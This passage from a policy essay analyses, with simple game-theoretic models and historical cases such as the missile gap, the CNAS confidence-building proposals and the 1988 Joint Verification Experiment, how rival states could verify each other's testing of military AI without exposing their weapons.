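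The build-up continued after the missile gap had disappeared. The Eisenhower administration had planned 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964. In autumn 1961 McNamara recommended 1,000 by mid-1967, along with 656 submarine-launched missiles. The Bureau of the Budget and one of Kennedy's advisers argued unsuccessfully for cuts to the missile programme. By then, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara was justifying the force by its ability to strike back at Soviet bases and still hold weapons in reserve. It is therefore unclear how much smaller the force would have been with accurate estimates from the start. Better information may do little to reverse a build-up once a government has found other reasons for it.

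The missile gap is strong evidence that secrecy can lead a state to overestimate a rival's capability, but it provides much less evidence about safety. The histories describe the United States spending more and building faster, but they don't show that American engineers skipped tests because they thought they were behind. Americans also worried about how many missiles the Soviets had, and little about whether the Soviets were careless. What analysts did learn about Soviet testing, from the slow pace of launches and the explosion of 1960, generally made them less alarmed.

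### Claims that a rival will not hold back

Arguments for speed in military AI often rely on what a rival might do. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". CNAS quotes him to show how competition could push people out of military decisions. It also notes that Chinese scholars write about a "battlefield singularity" and American scholars about "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for humans to control.

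Work's question was hypothetical and included no evidence that any competitor was fielding such machines. He also assumed that fast, bad decisions would win. If they often led to defeat, a rival that relied on them would be easier to beat, and the United States would have less reason to copy it.

Recent American statements about AI in general justify speed by the value of coming first, without reference to how carefully China tests. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In September 2026 President Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues quote both, along with the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. They judge that China does not yet appear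 bent on racing to superintelligence.

A state's claim to be ahead is also a weak argument for haste, because in the 2013 model a state has to cut its tests only when its lead is narrow. To justify haste by a rival's carelessness, an official would have to show that the rival fields systems after fewer trials, or approves them despite known faults, and that this helps it win.

When a state keeps its testing secret, a charge that it tests carelessly is hard to prove or refute. If state A's officials say that state B tests its military AI carelessly, and B publishes nothing about its tests, A's public cannot check the claim. B's generals know how B tests, so they would know if the charge was false. They might then conclude that A was preparing an excuse to cut its own tests, and start cutting B's tests too.

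## How sight of a rival's testing could support restraint

State A could answer a false charge of careless testing by showing how it tests. The effect on state B's own testing depends on what B wants to do once it believes A. If B is willing to test carefully provided A does too, good evidence may be enough to persuade it. If B would rather cut corners while A keeps testing carefully, it will do so whatever A shows, unless it expects A to notice and respond.

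Two small games show the difference. Their numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and are not estimates of what real armies could gain or lose.

### When each side wants to match the other

In the first game, A and B each decide whether to test a new drone swarm fully or cut corners. The table shows A's scores, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B tests | B cuts corners |
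|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4 | 0 |
| A cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, it expects a payoff of 4*p* from testing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from cutting corners. A should therefore test only if *p* is at least 2/3.

Suppose A thinks B is as likely to test as not. A then cuts corners, although both sides would score 4 if they could trust each other to test. Credible evidence that B tests can change what A does. To raise A's estimate from one half to two thirds, the evidence must be twice as likely to appear if B tests as if B does not. If A is more suspicious and starts at one quarter, the evidence must be six times as likely to appear if B tests to bring A's estimate to two thirds.

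Evidence can also make A less careful, because it may show that B is careless. Suppose A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B tests. Without further evidence, A tests. If A could see B's choice, it would find B skipping tests a quarter of the time, and would then skip them too. A's expected score would rise from 3 to 3.5, but A would test less often. If A's estimate were 50 per cent, seeing B's choice would instead make A test more often, going from never to half the time. Disclosure therefore helps most between suspicious rivals and can do harm between rivals who trust each other. Players in the company race tended to match a rival's carelessness, which is consistent with this.

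This objection is weaker when B knows in advance that A will see what B does. B then scores 4 by testing, because A will test too, and only 2 by cutting corners. So the objection applies mainly to leaks and spying, which reveal habits that a military formed in secret, and less to disclosure that both sides arrange before they decide how to test.

Disclosure may also show a state that its rival is slow enough to beat. If state A publishes that it flies every new version of its swarm for 500 hours in five climates, state B can estimate when the swarm will be ready. Suppose A needs 12 months. If B can complete its full programme in 10, it learns that it can test everything and still finish first. If B needs 14, it may be tempted to cut tests so that it finishes in 11.

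B would gain nothing by this in the first game, because it gets 3 for cutting corners against a tester and 4 for testing. The danger is greater when being first is worth more, as it may be for a weapon that either side expects to decide a war. A could reduce the danger by publishing which tests every system must pass but not when the tests begin. Seeing that a rival is slow does not always encourage haste. American analysts became less alarmed in 1959 when they saw how slowly the Soviets were testing their missiles.

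### When cutting corners is tempting

In the second game, a side that cuts corners while the other tests scores 5 instead of 3, and the other scores stay the same. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. Even proof that B tests would not change A's choice, because A would score 5 by cutting corners and 4 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the first game a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

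Seeing B's tests repeatedly can help if the race has many rounds, though seeing them only once is useless here. A round might be one version of the swarm's software. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round, so that at δ = 0.8 a point in the next round is worth 0.8 of a point now. The weight is lower if a government is impatient or if the race may soon end.

Suppose both sides begin by testing, and both cut corners for good once either detects the other cheating. If A cheats for one round, it gains 1 point. If B detects this, A's score falls from 4 to 2 in every later round, a total loss of 2δ/(1 − δ). When B detects cheating with probability *q*, A has no reason to cheat as long as *q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, or

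*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/2δ.

At δ = 0.8 the later loss is worth 8 points, so a 12.5 per cent chance of detection is enough to sustain restraint. The required chance is about 6 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 50 per cent at δ = 0.5. Below δ = 1/3, even certain detection cannot sustain restraint.

Poor monitoring can still support restraint if the rivals expect to go on competing for a long time. This is encouraging for military AI, where a rival's tests are hard to observe. But this conclusion assumes that states never mistake honest testing for cheating, and that when they discover cheating, they do so before the next round.

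#### False alarms

Neither assumption is safe. In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985, online 2011), Downs, Rocke and Siverson list strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control among the sources of uncertainty in arms races. If a drone accidentally strikes a customs post, the other side may take the accident as proof of cheating, even if the drone had passed every test.

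Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any round when both sides test. Restraint is then worth less, because it will probably collapse even if neither side cheats. At δ = 0.8, the chance of an alarm when one side cheats has to rise from 12.5 to 20 per cent to deter cheating. Even then, a false alarm ends restraint after 20 rounds on average.

The two sides could instead cut corners for a few rounds after an alarm and then go back to testing. The next table shows how likely an alarm must be after cheating for each kind of response.

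| Response to an alarm | No false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut corners for good | 12.5% | 20% |
| Both cut corners for three rounds | 26% | 33% |

The shorter response punishes cheating less, so it needs better monitoring, but it limits the damage from mistakes. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, both sides would test in about 87 per cent of rounds over the long run. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) draws on the same theory of repeated games. When monitoring is imperfect, parties may be punished even if everyone follows the agreement, but cooperation can still leave them better off than a single round would allow.

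#### Slow detection

If B always discovers cheating but takes several rounds to do so, A can collect 5 points a round until then. At δ = 0.8, restraint holds with a delay of four rounds but not five.

A small chance of discovery in every round can deter cheating better than certain discovery on a known date. A one in eight chance each round is just enough to deter A, even though B would take eight rounds on average to catch it. Certain discovery after five rounds is not enough. When discovery is possible in every round, A might be caught almost at once, and it loses the most when punishment comes early.

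The time available to respond may also shrink. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. Each must be able to respond in time if the other secretly continues. The less time a country would have to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

In Gan's example, one country is six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the agreed pause, and after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until about month 32. A follower with as much computing power as the leader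 would need only 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These dates depend on assumed payoffs, and pausing development differs from promising to test, but something similar could happen with drones. A state that tests carefully while building more factories every year could field a half-tested swarm sooner and in larger numbers if it stopped testing carefully. Monitoring that was fast enough at first could later be too slow.

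### Which game military AI resembles

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing is so dangerous that each state should prefer to hold back if the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down to improve safety loses ground. The paper defends this by arguing that defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than misaligned AI. But the formula leaves out accidents, so the prisoner's dilemma follows almost directly from how the model defines security.

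*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for evaluating AI models, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister's best outcome is to speed up work on autonomous drones while the rival genuinely limits its own. The benchmark's designers chose these payoffs, so the scenarios are not evidence about real ministers. The distinction is still useful, because two states could be in a prisoner's dilemma over how many drones to build and a stag hunt over how thoroughly to test them.

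The earlier calculations suggest that whether seeing a rival's testing supports restraint depends largely on enmity, *e*. A state choosing between full testing and a shortened programme wants to match its rival only when *e* is below 0.8.

Whether the firms race also depends on the risk of an accident. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when this risk is low. At moderate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the first game, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint, but does not rule out racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology.

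In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot see each other clearly, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first.

A less hopeful possibility is that both sides prefer a world where neither is careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players earned more per round, setbacks aside, when both chose Unsafe than when both chose Safe. Over the whole race, a pair who always played Safe could expect 59 points each, while a pair who always played Unsafe could expect 68 before accounting for setbacks. Reducing the 68 by the maximum risk of a setback leaves about 61 points in the group where that risk was 10 per cent and 27 in the group where it was 60 per cent. Players in the 10 per cent group therefore had no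 shared interest in caution.

Two armies could be in the same position if their weapons' mistakes mostly killed people neither government cared much about. Seeing each other's tests would then give neither a reason to test more.

Enmity is probably low for most peacetime upgrades, so the first game describes them better. The second better describes a crisis or a system that leaders expect to settle a war. In those cases δ is likely to be low, since the winner of one round may not have to face another. A low δ makes restraint harder to sustain when monitoring matters most.

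#### Doubt about the other side's game

Two states can both be in the first game and still fail to test because each fears the other is in the second. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* how even a small doubt of this kind can grow until an arms race is certain.

Suppose that each state has a private gain from speed, which adds between 0 and 1.05 points to its score in the first game whenever it cuts corners, with every value in that range equally likely. About 5 per cent of states gain more than 1 point and always cut corners. Because a rival might be one of these, testing becomes too risky for states that gain slightly less, and the share that cuts corners rises to 18 per cent. This makes testing too risky for states with even smaller gains, and the share rises to 57 per cent and finally to 100, although 95 per cent of states would rather that both sides tested.

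If two such states could show each other their test programmes before choosing, both could test whenever neither gained more than 1 point from speed. That condition would hold for about 91 per cent of pairs.

Talk alone can sometimes have much the same effect, even though every state wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find that some states care more about knowing what their rival will do than about calming it. These states do better by sending an aggressive message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes any doubt about whether it will. The most peaceful and the most aggressive states send a conciliatory message. If aggressive states are rare enough, two conciliatory messages are good evidence that both sides will hold back, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

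Talk cannot support restraint if both sides know they are in a prisoner's dilemma. It also cannot resolve false alarms. A state whose drones have crossed a border by mistake needs evidence that it was a mistake, because a state that had attacked on purpose would offer the same excuse.

### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Most proposals for openness about military testing are voluntary confidence-building measures. CNAS cites four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting readiness and operations.

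In arms control, states agree to limits, such as not researching, developing, producing, fielding or using a certain weapon. Fujimoto and Benz write that confidence-building measures instead reduce risk through transparency and cooperation. The two overlap, since a limit on exercises near a border counts as confidence-building even though it restricts what an army can do.

The two kinds of agreement also carry different risks if one side stops complying. If A secretly breaks a treaty banning autonomous swarms, B may face a weapon it has given up. If A stops publishing how it tests, B loses some information but still has its weapons. B is exposed only if it has cut its programme because it trusted A. CNAS warns that this could happen with a code of conduct, and that democracies might be more at risk because they are more likely to keep agreements they have signed.

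*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists several practical advantages of these measures. Governments can start with small steps, involve fewer parties, change the measures as the technology changes, and risk less credibility than they would in a treaty. The same features make the measures easier to abandon, so participation alone is not strong evidence of a rival's restraint.

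The best-known examples date from the Cold War. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their warships. Later examples have a mixed record. Agreements between China and India did not prevent the fighting on their border in 2020, but CNAS thinks they probably reduced the death toll, because both sides generally avoided using firearms.

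Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from the early cases that such measures are unlikely to succeed today unless governments adapt them to current conditions. One difference is that a naval officer can see a warship come too close, but nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether its software has been tested.

### Five proposals and the case against them

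In their 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offer their proposals as ideas for discussion. Five of the proposals concern testing and accidents: public commitments to testing, publication of test processes, common standards, shared civilian research on safety, and an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. A rival could learn much more from some of these than from others.

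#### Public commitments

Defence leaders could declare, alone or jointly, that they will test military AI thoroughly before using it. Horowitz and Scharre see few drawbacks. They argue that officials who want more testing could cite the declaration inside their own bureaucracy, so it might do some good even if no rival believed it.

A rival may well not believe a state that says it tests carefully, because a careless state can say the same. In the naval accord of 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but Baliga and Sjöström describe Hitler as signing treaties with no intention of respecting them. A state could likewise publish strict test procedures for show, while its officers waive them whenever a programme runs late.

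Sincere states also have trouble being believed. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), the transcript of a panel discussion, Horowitz suggested that some groups do not believe the United States when it describes its policy on autonomous weapons. People who trust the Defense Department's procedures expect it to hold back weapons it cannot test properly, while people who distrust them expect it to take short cuts. Horowitz thought the best evidence of American care was what the military had deployed.

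One reply is that a state can back its commitment to test with a public step that would leave it worse off if it were insincere. In the first game, a state that means to cut corners gains 1 point by persuading its rival to test, since its score rises from 2 to 3. A state that means to test gains 2 points, since both sides then score 4 instead of 2. If the public step lowers a state's score by 1.5 points, only a state that means to test gains by taking it.

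This fails in the second game, where the insincere state gains 3 points by deceiving its rival and the sincere one still gains only 2. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the insincere state would also deter the sincere one. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the same difficulty with promises not to exploit a decisive advantage in AI. Even a very aggressive government would have to lose more by breaking the promise than it expected to gain.

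A step can still work in the second game if it costs a sincere state less than an insincere one. An army that really tests needs ranges, instruments and trained staff anyway, while an army that doesn't would have to pay for them just to appear to test. CNAS similarly says that public statements would carry more weight alongside major investments in testing. But a test range doesn't prove that anyone acts on the results, so rivals would also want some way to check the claims directly.

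*Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a government can be sincere when it sends a signal and aggressive later if its leaders or their aims change. This is a smaller problem for testing than for a single irreversible decision about a decisive weapon, because a new government would have to cut tests on one system after another, and each cut would give its rivals another chance to notice.

A rival may publish its testing practices only for show. This is a strong objection to relying on declarations, but a weaker one when disclosure includes costly institutions and continues for years.

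#### Publishing how a military tests

Governments could publish their test processes without the results or technical details. A published process is much better evidence than a declaration because it contains specific claims that later events may contradict. If one government says it tests every update for three months and a rival sees a new version in service after two weeks, the rival has a reason to ask questions.

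If openness leads a rival to test more, however, the rival's weapons will also work better. Horowitz and Scharre regard this as the main drawback of all their proposals on testing. They say governments would have to weigh the danger of a reliable enemy weapon against the danger of an accident-prone one.

Suppose that in the first game, testing makes a side's swarm fight better, so each side loses *k* points whenever the other tests. A loses these points whether or not it tests, so it should still test if it thinks the probability that B will test is at least 2/3. But if both sides test, each scores 4 − *k*. If *k* is more than 2, both would be better off if neither tested. The objection therefore gives A no reason to neglect its own tests, though it may give A a reason not to help B with its tests.

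Whether A should share its test methods with B depends a great deal on how likely war is. Suppose that sharing would halve the yearly chance that B's swarm causes a serious border incident, from 4 per cent to 2, but would make A's losses 10 per cent heavier in a war. If the yearly chance of war is 1 per cent, sharing is worthwhile for A as long as an incident does more than 5 per cent as much harm as a war, as it would, for instance, if more than one incident in 20 led to war. If war has already begun, A should not share its methods. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the objection is much stronger in wartime than in peacetime.

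In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. But according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers were reluctant to share the technology with Pakistan. They feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk.

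RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can also help people drive faster. Similarly, an army that trusts its drone swarm may send it on more dangerous missions.

The reply to the objection is fairly convincing if countries publish only their processes. Knowing that A has an independent approval office would help B's engineers very little. A country that can build a drone swarm probably already knows that it should test it in the desert, and is more likely to lack the time or patience to do so than the knowledge. The objection is stronger against sharing detailed test methods or the techniques that make a target recogniser reliable.

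#### Common standards

States could go further and agree on what counts as adequate testing. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that such standards would be neither enforceable nor verifiable, but think like-minded states could rally around them.

Standards would also make disclosures easier to interpret. If A says it flew its swarm for 500 hours, B can't tell how thorough the testing was, because the swarm might have flown all those hours in good weather over the same field. A standard that listed the conditions to test, such as jamming, heat and civilian traffic, would let B compare A's claim with its own practice. It could also reduce false alarms caused by the two armies meaning different things by "a full test".

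Writing a standard would be hard. In the CNAS discussion, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, said it was then unclear how to test machine learning systems, because they differed so much from older kinds of automation. A standard could also go out of date quickly, and states could then comply with it and still miss the failures that mattered most.

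#### Shared civilian research

Civilian scientists from rival countries could study AI safety together. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, a joint American and Soviet space flight.

Experts disagree about whether joint safety research would give away military advantages. Shoker and colleagues argue that safety and performance are separate lines of research, so states can cooperate on safety while limiting access to performance research. Bucknall and colleagues and RAND cite training a model on people's ratings of its answers as a counterexample, because it can make the model safer but also more capable or more obedient to whatever values its developer chooses. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint work could expose secrets or let one side plant hidden weaknesses in shared software.

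The counterexample shows that the separation is not reliable, though it may hold for some topics. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification and shared protocols the most suitable. RAND prefers less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. It says the United States could learn from China here, because all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting.

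Of the five proposals, shared civilian research would show the least about how a rival's army tests. Scientists who worked together on reliable image recognition would learn almost nothing about whether either army had tested its drones. The benefit would come later and indirectly, if their militaries adopted methods from the research, or if the scientists came to know people whom their governments could consult in a crisis.

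#### An agreement on incidents

The last proposal would adapt the Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous ships and aircraft. It could include rules on how close they may come to each other, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and a hotline for asking what a drone was doing. Horowitz and Scharre suggest, for example, that autonomous systems should never fire unless fired on first.

Rules for how drones behave have the great advantage that one state can see whether another's drones obey them without seeing the drones' code. The best rules would also be self-enforcing, meaning that a state would harm itself by breaking them. Rules fail when states gain too much by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China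 signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft continued.

An incidents agreement could also provide the repeated evidence needed in the second game. Suppose both sides agree to keep their swarms away from a border. A fully tested swarm strays across it on one patrol in 1,000, and a poorly tested one on one patrol in 100. If both sides treat any crossing as cheating and respond by permanently cutting corners on testing, then at δ = 0.8 about 20 observed patrols by each side per round would be enough to remove the incentive to cut tests. This figure allows for false alarms, which would still end restraint after about 25 rounds on average. A milder response would make mistakes less harmful but require more patrols.

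Patrols near a border in peacetime would show only part of what B needs to know. A could test its navigation software thoroughly but neglect its targeting software, and B might not find out until a war began.

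## How test claims could be checked without exposing the weapon

To find out how A tests its targeting software, B would need access to A's test ranges, computers or records, which hold many of the swarm's other secrets. B's inspectors might get proof that A is careful, but they might also get a good idea of how to beat its drones.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many agreements to limit weapons. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Inspections must reveal enough to give the inspecting state a good chance of detecting cheating, but not so much that it would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

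Some level of openness will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspectors learn only whether the other side is complying. The transparency-security trade-off arises because inspectors may also learn other things, and if they learn too much, there may be no level of openness that supports a deal. The trade-off is most severe at sites where a state keeps other secrets, as it usually does at weapons factories and military bases.

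The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section can show how the room for a deal disappears. In that game, careful testing by both sides is worth 2 points a round more to A than carelessness by both, and A gains 1 point by cheating once. Suppose that B's tests are easy to watch, but that giving B a chance *q* of catching A also costs A *cq* points a round, because B learns things it could use in a war. If detection ends both the deal and the inspections, A has no reason to cheat as long as

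*q*(2 − *cq*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.8 and *c* = 0, any detection chance of at least 12.5 per cent is enough, as before. At *c* = 3, the chance has to be between 17 and 50 per cent. Below that range A can cheat too easily, and above it the inspections harm A so much that it has little to lose by ending the deal. At *c* = 4 only a chance of exactly 25 per cent works, and at any higher *c* no detection chance works. The calculation leaves out B's temptation to exploit what it has learned, which would narrow the range further.

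Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. A military whose testers have found a serious fault has much the same reason to oppose inspections.

A refusal to admit inspectors can also mislead. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had none. If A keeps B away from a test range, B should be cautious about concluding that A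 doesn't test.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself, and the final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Both sides knew that some violations might escape notice. The sensor was one reason for the agreement. Another was that Soviet political leaders had decided their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

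An arrangement about testing could probably work with looser monitoring than the weapons limits Coe and Vaynman studied. In their model, the need for monitoring grows with the advantage a state can gain by cheating. A state may gain a few months by secretly skipping some tests, which is less than the advantage of secretly breaking a ban and getting a weapon its rival doesn't have. But the secrets around a test range are as sensitive as any in the cases they studied.

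### What a test report gives away

Suppose A flies its swarm for 100 hours in each of five climates and records 40 cases in which a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, or a tank for something harmless. Of these, 36 happen in the desert, and the other four happen in forest, farmland, mountains or on the coast. A's engineers need the desert figure to fix the fault, but B's generals would want it too, to decide where to fight.

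A could publish only the total, 40 errors in 500 hours. B would then learn roughly how reliable the swarm is, but not where it fails. However, several totals together can reveal more. If A later reports four errors in 400 hours, and satellite images show that the desert range was closed that month, B can guess where the other 36 errors came from, unless the software has changed much.

B could also use the total to judge A's capability. B might learn that the two swarms are closely matched, which is when racers in the 2013 model cut safety most. If A wants to show only that it tests carefully, it should publish how much it tests, under what conditions and who can refuse approval, but no failure rates.

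### A ladder of disclosure

A can support its claim in several ways, from publishing a policy to providing technical proof. Stronger evidence usually requires more access to the weapon, although outside certifiers and secure computers might reduce how much access is needed.

| What A offers | What it proves | What it leaks | How A could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | What A's officers are supposed to do | Almost nothing | Waive the rules in practice |
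| Test budgets and staff | That A has the means to test | Rough size of A's programmes | Count other work as testing |
| Test procedures | What A counts as a full test | Conditions that A leaves out | Follow a shorter procedure in secret |
| Witnessed trials | That a trial took place, and how the system behaved | Speed, formation, sensors and tactics | Choose easy conditions or load special software |
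| Pass or fail, certified by a third party | That the system met a standard | Little, if B sees a single result | Retake the test until it passes, or influence the certifier |
| Technical proof | That a given model took a given test | Little, if the hardware is secure | Tamper with the hardware, or field another model |

#### Documents, budgets and procedures

A policy document is useful mainly as a promise that B can compare with later events. Budgets and staff numbers are slightly better evidence, particularly when they fall, because A has little reason to invent a cut but might well exaggerate an increase. If A doubles its number of AI programmes while its test staff shrinks by a third, each programme has a third as many testers as before. But staff numbers become harder to interpret as militaries automate more of their testing, because a smaller office may then run more tests.

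Disclosing military spending is less risky for some countries than for others. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections pose less risk to a state with a free press, since rivals already know much of what inspectors would find. A government that keeps its whole defence budget secret would reveal far more by publishing the part that pays for tests.

Test procedures can reveal weaknesses by omission. If A lists five climates and none of them is arctic, B may conclude that the swarm has never flown in snow. A could avoid this by promising to test in every climate where its commanders may use the swarm, without naming those climates. The promise would be harder to check, because B would not know which trials to look for.

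#### Witnessed trials

A few witnessed flights are poor evidence of reliability. B would have to see 299 flights in a row without a serious mistake to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 goes wrong, and nearly 3,000 to be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 does. By then B's observers would know a great deal about the swarm's speed, formations and sensors.

Checking whether A carries out its tests takes far fewer visits. Suppose A says it will fly 3,000 test flights this year and announces the time and place of each a day ahead. B sends observers to 30 of them, chosen at random. If A's crews skip one announced flight in ten, B has a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one skipped flight. The observers could stand some distance away, and for outdoor flights satellites might do some of the checking. B would learn that the drones flew, but not whether anyone recorded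 the failures or fixed them.

A could also choose which behaviour to show. B cares a great deal about whether A's drones turn back at a border, land when they lose their radio link and obey an order to stop. Testing these behaviours reveals little about how well the drones find tanks. A could hold the tests at a range with no other secret equipment for inspectors to see. The nuclear deal with Iran followed similar reasoning. Coe and Vaynman note that it allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

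A could rig any demonstration because it controls the software. If B picked ten drones at random from a hangar of 100, A could not prepare just a few special ones. But A could load cautious software onto all 100 the night before and remove it the day after.

#### Certificates from a third party

An outside certifier could see the whole test and tell B only whether the swarm passed. Coe and Vaynman write that, in principle, this removes the trade-off altogether. But B has to believe that the certifier would report a failure, and A has to believe that B's spies have not joined the certifier's staff. Few states would assume that after American intelligence penetrated the inspections in Iraq.

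The certificate would have to give a single overall result, because a separate pass or fail for each climate would again show B that it should fight in the desert. The certificate should also record how many times A attempted the test. A system with only a 10 per cent chance of passing on each attempt has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20, so a certificate that leaves out the failed attempts could be nearly worthless.

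### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem for nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to an explosive power, or yield, of 150 kilotons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the two countries had never before agreed to share data about their nuclear testing programmes. But they disagreed about how to verify the limit, and did not ratify the treaty for 16 years.

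The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that the shock wave from an underground explosion starts out faster when the yield is larger. Engineers lower a cable into a second hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens shows how fast the wave is moving. This method is more intrusive than measuring seismic waves from a distance, because it brings foreign engineers and their instruments very close to a nuclear weapon.

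The two governments agreed to try the rival methods on real explosions. They measured a test together in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in September at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. In a 1988 statement (Reagan Library), the White House said the United States hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) used seismic waves recorded far away to estimate the yield of the Soviet test at 113 kilotons.

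Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, with a long protocol on inspections. The treaty text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library (1974), includes several ways to measure a yield without learning about the bomb's design:

- The host country supplied an "anti-intrusiveness device" for each of the visitors' cables, which blocked any signal unrelated to the yield. Both sides had to approve the type of device, and neither could touch it unless the other was watching.

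- The visitors could bring two identical sets of recording equipment. The host chose one for the measurement and could spend up to 30 days examining the other for hidden sensors.

- After the explosion, the visitors made two identical copies of the data. The host picked one, and the visitors kept the other and nothing else.

- When the visitors had a right to examine the canister that held the bomb, they could measure and inspect only the outside.

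Neither side had to trust the other's equipment. If the visitors had hidden a sensor in both sets, the host would probably have found it. If they had hidden it in only one, there would have been an even chance that the host took that set away to examine.

Some participants valued the personal contact more than the procedures. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Participants may overrate what they achieved, and relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the experiment was as much a result of trust between the governments as a cause of it. The protocol was also little used, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990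 and the United States in September 1992.

The comparison with software is weakest on what to measure. Both countries agreed on what a kiloton was and could calculate an explosion's yield from the speed of its shock wave, but there is no similar unit for careful testing. Outsiders can also check a nuclear test independently because it shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while B could not detect whether A had run or skipped a million simulated flights. Each underground explosion took months to prepare, whereas A may change the swarm's software every week.

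The experiment also dealt with capability, since it measured a bomb's power while hiding its design. B, however, would want evidence of A's care that doesn't reveal the swarm's power. The experiment's method, which lets only one agreed signal through a filter that both sides have examined, could still work for software, with a computer chip as the filter.

### Proving which model took which test

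Suppose A wants to show B that a particular target-recognition model passed a particular test, but B must not see the model and A must not see the test in advance. They could proceed as follows.

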